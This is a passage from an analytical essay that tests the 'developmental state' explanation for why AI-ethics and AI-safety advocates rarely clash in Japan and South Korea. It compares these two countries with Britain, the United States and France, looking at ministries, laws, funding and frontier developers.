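Her description of who makes AI policy supports the comparison. She notes that the science ministry, MSIT, dominates the National AI Strategy Committee, and that the government largely left out the gender equality ministry and the competition regulator. She wants officials to treat AI as social policy as well as industrial policy. She also criticizes how the AI Basic Act treats "human rights and safety", grouping the two concerns as the theory predicts a protection camp would.

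The comparison holds less well for politics. In the 1970s South Korea was a dictatorship, and a campaigner who got in the way of a growth project risked prison. Chang's colleagues have since stopped an airport surveillance project, kept "allow first, regulate later" out of the Basic Act, and argued their case through a state human rights commission. The economic strategy has changed as well. South Korea is spending about 530 billion won by 2027 on its own foundation models, which suggests it is not content to be a subcontractor.

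Chang also mentions a cause unrelated to Korea's past. She says political and economic trends abroad, including the weakening of democracy, now affect the country "almost in real time". If Seoul is partly following Washington, the legacy of the 1970s explains less.

### Two developmental states with different politics

Japan and South Korea share the legacy of the developmental state, so it can't explain where they differ. South Korea's AI law carries fines and Japan's doesn't, and only South Korea has an organised coalition of campaigners. The legacy evidently doesn't determine what kind of law a country writes either. Park divides governments into those that write general rules for AI and those that adapt the existing rules for each field. South Korea is in the first group with the European Union, Brazil and Vietnam. Japan is in the second with the United States, Britain and Singapore,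 which scholars also often call a developmental state.

A defender could answer that the theory is meant to explain only what the two countries have in common, the weak rivalry. But the differences still weaken one step of the argument, because a country can evidently have a weak rivalry without appointed councils. Japanese officials put Hiroshi Yamakawa and Arisa Ema on the same council years before ChatGPT, which may well have helped the two sides get along. South Korean officials mostly excluded the rights groups, yet those groups did not turn against safety advocates either, and even asked for a stricter rule on frontier models.

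Korea's campaigners have fought MSIT over AI since 2023 and show no sign of stopping. The Korean case therefore also rules out the explanation that the rivalry is weak because growth-minded states make campaigners timid.

### Britain and the United States promote AI too

Britain and the United States both had a public quarrel between ethics and safety advocates in 2023, even though their governments also promoted technology industries. In March of that year, the month of the pause letter, the British government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Park quotes its promise not to "assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies". British officials wanted growth and, like Japanese officials, wanted public trust partly because it would help people adopt AI. The department responsible covers science, innovation and technology, much as MSIT does in Seoul, and Britain's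 AI Safety Institute became part of it. The American institute was in the Department of Commerce, and Congress had passed a law in 2022 to put more than $50 billion into making and researching semiconductors.

The table sets out the features that might matter.

| | Japan | South Korea | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government promotes AI for growth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main ministry promotes industry | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part; several departments share the work |
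| General AI law | Yes, no penalties | Yes, with fines | No | No federal law |
| Campaigners on present harms | Mostly by profession | Organised coalition | Yes | Yes |
| Funded groups on catastrophic risk | Almost none | None well documented | Yes | Yes |
| Home to a leading frontier developer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public debate in English | Little | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Open ethics–safety rivalry | Little sign | Little sign | Yes | Yes |

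All four governments promote AI for growth, so that can't explain why the rivalry is weak in some of these countries and strong in others. Funded safety groups, frontier developers and the English language all correlate with the rivalry, and four countries are too few to tell which of the three explains it. But the comparison does show that a government's focus on growth does not prevent the rivalry.

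I don't see a definition of "developmental state" that would rescue the theory by including Tokyo and Seoul in 2026 and excluding London. A strict definition would require a pilot ministry and a tradition of guidance. That would exclude Washington and London, which promote industry but have neither, but Japan and South Korea may not qualify either. METI has few AI experts and little to threaten companies with, and South Korea's president hires from the companies his officials are supposed to steer. A looser definition that covers any state that puts growth first would include most rich countries. Industrial policy is now "a global phenomenon", according to CSIS's *Export Nation or Ecosystem Power*.

 

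The explanation fits better when a government changes course. In its report on Japan, CSIS dates a worldwide turn from safety to growth to early 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office and governments met in Paris for an AI summit. Trump's administration then tried to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate refused. Ethics and safety organisations both opposed the ban, and the Future of Life Institute has since also taken up the issues of jobs and concentrated power. This is consistent with the idea that a strong push for growth drives the two camps together. But the institute had begun to speak about present harms in 2023, well before the turn, so the turn can't be the only cause. A growth-first government may calm an existing rivalry, but the British case suggests it doesn't stop one from starting.

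### South Korea and France

France is a useful comparison because its state also has a long history of backing national technology champions. *Traveling AI-essentialism and national AI strategies* (Jongheon Kim, 2023) compares the French and South Korean AI strategies and the ideas about computing behind them. It finds that both governments talked about AI in a shared way, which Kim calls AI-essentialism. Political and business leaders present the advance of AI as natural and inevitable, and this justifies spending more on it.

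South Korea tied this language to "technological developmentalism", roughly the belief that a nation develops by mastering technology, while France tied it to the "American challenge", the fear that American companies would leave Europe behind. Kim traces the difference to each country's successes and failures in computing in the second half of the twentieth century, and finds that the difference affected the specific measures in each strategy.

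This only partly supports the developmental-state explanation. Korea's past shapes its AI policy, as Chang Yeo-kyung says, but the case for growth came from abroad, and French leaders made it too. Another paper by Kim, *We are So Late as Always, but Not That Much*, examines the Korean habit of describing the country as behind in AI governance, a worry that the French and Japanese governments would recognise.

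Kim studied strategies and did not examine whether French ethics and safety researchers get along. This is worth studying because France has a strong state, a language other than English and a serious model developer in Mistral. A weak rivalry there would suggest that state leadership or language matters more than having a developer at home, while a bitter rivalry would be evidence against both explanations.

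### What the other explanations can and cannot do

Ichikawa's working paper gives four reasons why countries regulate AI differently: social norms, the number of harmful incidents, the system of government, and international strategy. The paper is about rules against unfairness and does not discuss the rivalry, but two of the reasons are relevant to it.

Ichikawa argues that the United States had many scandals over racial bias because it adopted AI early in a society already divided by race. Japan had adopted less AI, and by early 2023 only the Rikunabi affair had become a big story. This may explain why Japan's ethics movement is smaller than America's, but it can't explain the weak rivalry, which South Korea shares despite having had plenty of scandals.

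Ichikawa points out that the European Union may use strict rules to help its own industry, by getting other countries to adopt standards that suit European companies. Britain tries to attract companies with lighter rules. Both approaches are industrial policy, so a government that puts industry first may still regulate heavily. The developmental-state explanation therefore needs more than an interest in growth to explain why METI favors soft law.

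MSIT's wish for authority, which Park emphasises, explains some parts of the Korean law that the pursuit of growth does not. A ministry that wanted only to promote AI would not have needed to supervise AI developers. But this wish for authority explains very little about how campaigners treat one another. It is also compatible with Johnson's theory, since the Japanese ministries he described fought constantly over jurisdiction.

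Culture doesn't easily explain the weak rivalry either, because Japan and South Korea both have one despite differing in how they picture robots and how worried their publics are. The cultural explanation may also reverse cause and effect. *Why do South Koreans love AI so much?* argues that the government's growth agenda "largely" engineered the public's enthusiasm. If so, calm opinion is partly a result of policy. The surveys don't settle this, because only about a fifth of South Koreans had heard a lot about AI in early 2025, which is low for a successful campaign.

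In Ichikawa's search data, Japanese interest in AI peaks around 2016, earlier than in the world as a whole, and then declines, so the debate did not simply arrive late there. South Koreans were also introduced to AI early, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in 2016. Organised work on catastrophic risk did come late. Most of the Japanese groups date from 2023 or after, when their founders could already see how badly the American argument was going. This might have made them more careful, though nobody seems to have asked them.

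The language barrier probably excludes the public and politicians from the debate more than it excludes researchers. Researchers in Tokyo were discussing the distraction argument in 2017, and Korean rights groups, who publish statements in English, can read the Stochastic Parrots reply. They had access to the argument but made little use of it.

The remaining explanations are the small size of the safety camp and the lack of frontier developers. Japanese safety groups have hardly any paid staff and do not take grants away from anyone else. Korean ethics campaigners have no well-documented safety organisation to compete with. This best explains why the two camps do not fight over money and posts, and it does not depend on a theory of the state.

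The growth-minded state is at most part of the reason Japan's ethics and safety groups are small and poor. A government more interested in social harms might have funded both fields. But the American safety movement grew largely on private money, some of it from people who had made fortunes in technology, and Japan's groups lack donors like that.

Frontier developers also matter because the distraction argument is partly an accusation against company heads who warn of extinction while selling the technology. Japan and South Korea have few executives who fit that description. According to the figures Jiyeun Chang cites, American organisations produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, Chinese organisations 15 and South Korean organisations one. Korean executives do influence policy, since two of them went straight into government. But they are there to promote growth, so a campaigner who objects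 can attack the growth policy directly, without accusing anyone of using extinction warnings as a distraction.

The developmental-state explanation and the shortage of frontier developers are hardest to tell apart here, because under both, Korean campaigners argue with people who promise prosperity. The two explanations differ in what should happen when Korean companies catch up. South Korea now ranks third in notable models, according to *Why do South Koreans love AI so much?*, and its government is paying for more. If the heads of LG or Naver begin to warn ministers about catastrophe, as their American counterparts did, rights groups will for the first time have someone to accuse of distraction.

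Japan may provide the opposite test. If Koskinen finds the donors he is seeking, Japan could soon have paid safety advocates without a leading developer. If those advocates start fighting with ethics researchers over posts and budgets, the earlier lack of conflict was mostly due to a lack of funding. If safety work grows in both countries and the two camps keep complaining about METI and MSIT rather than each other, the developmental-state explanation will be more credible than it is now.
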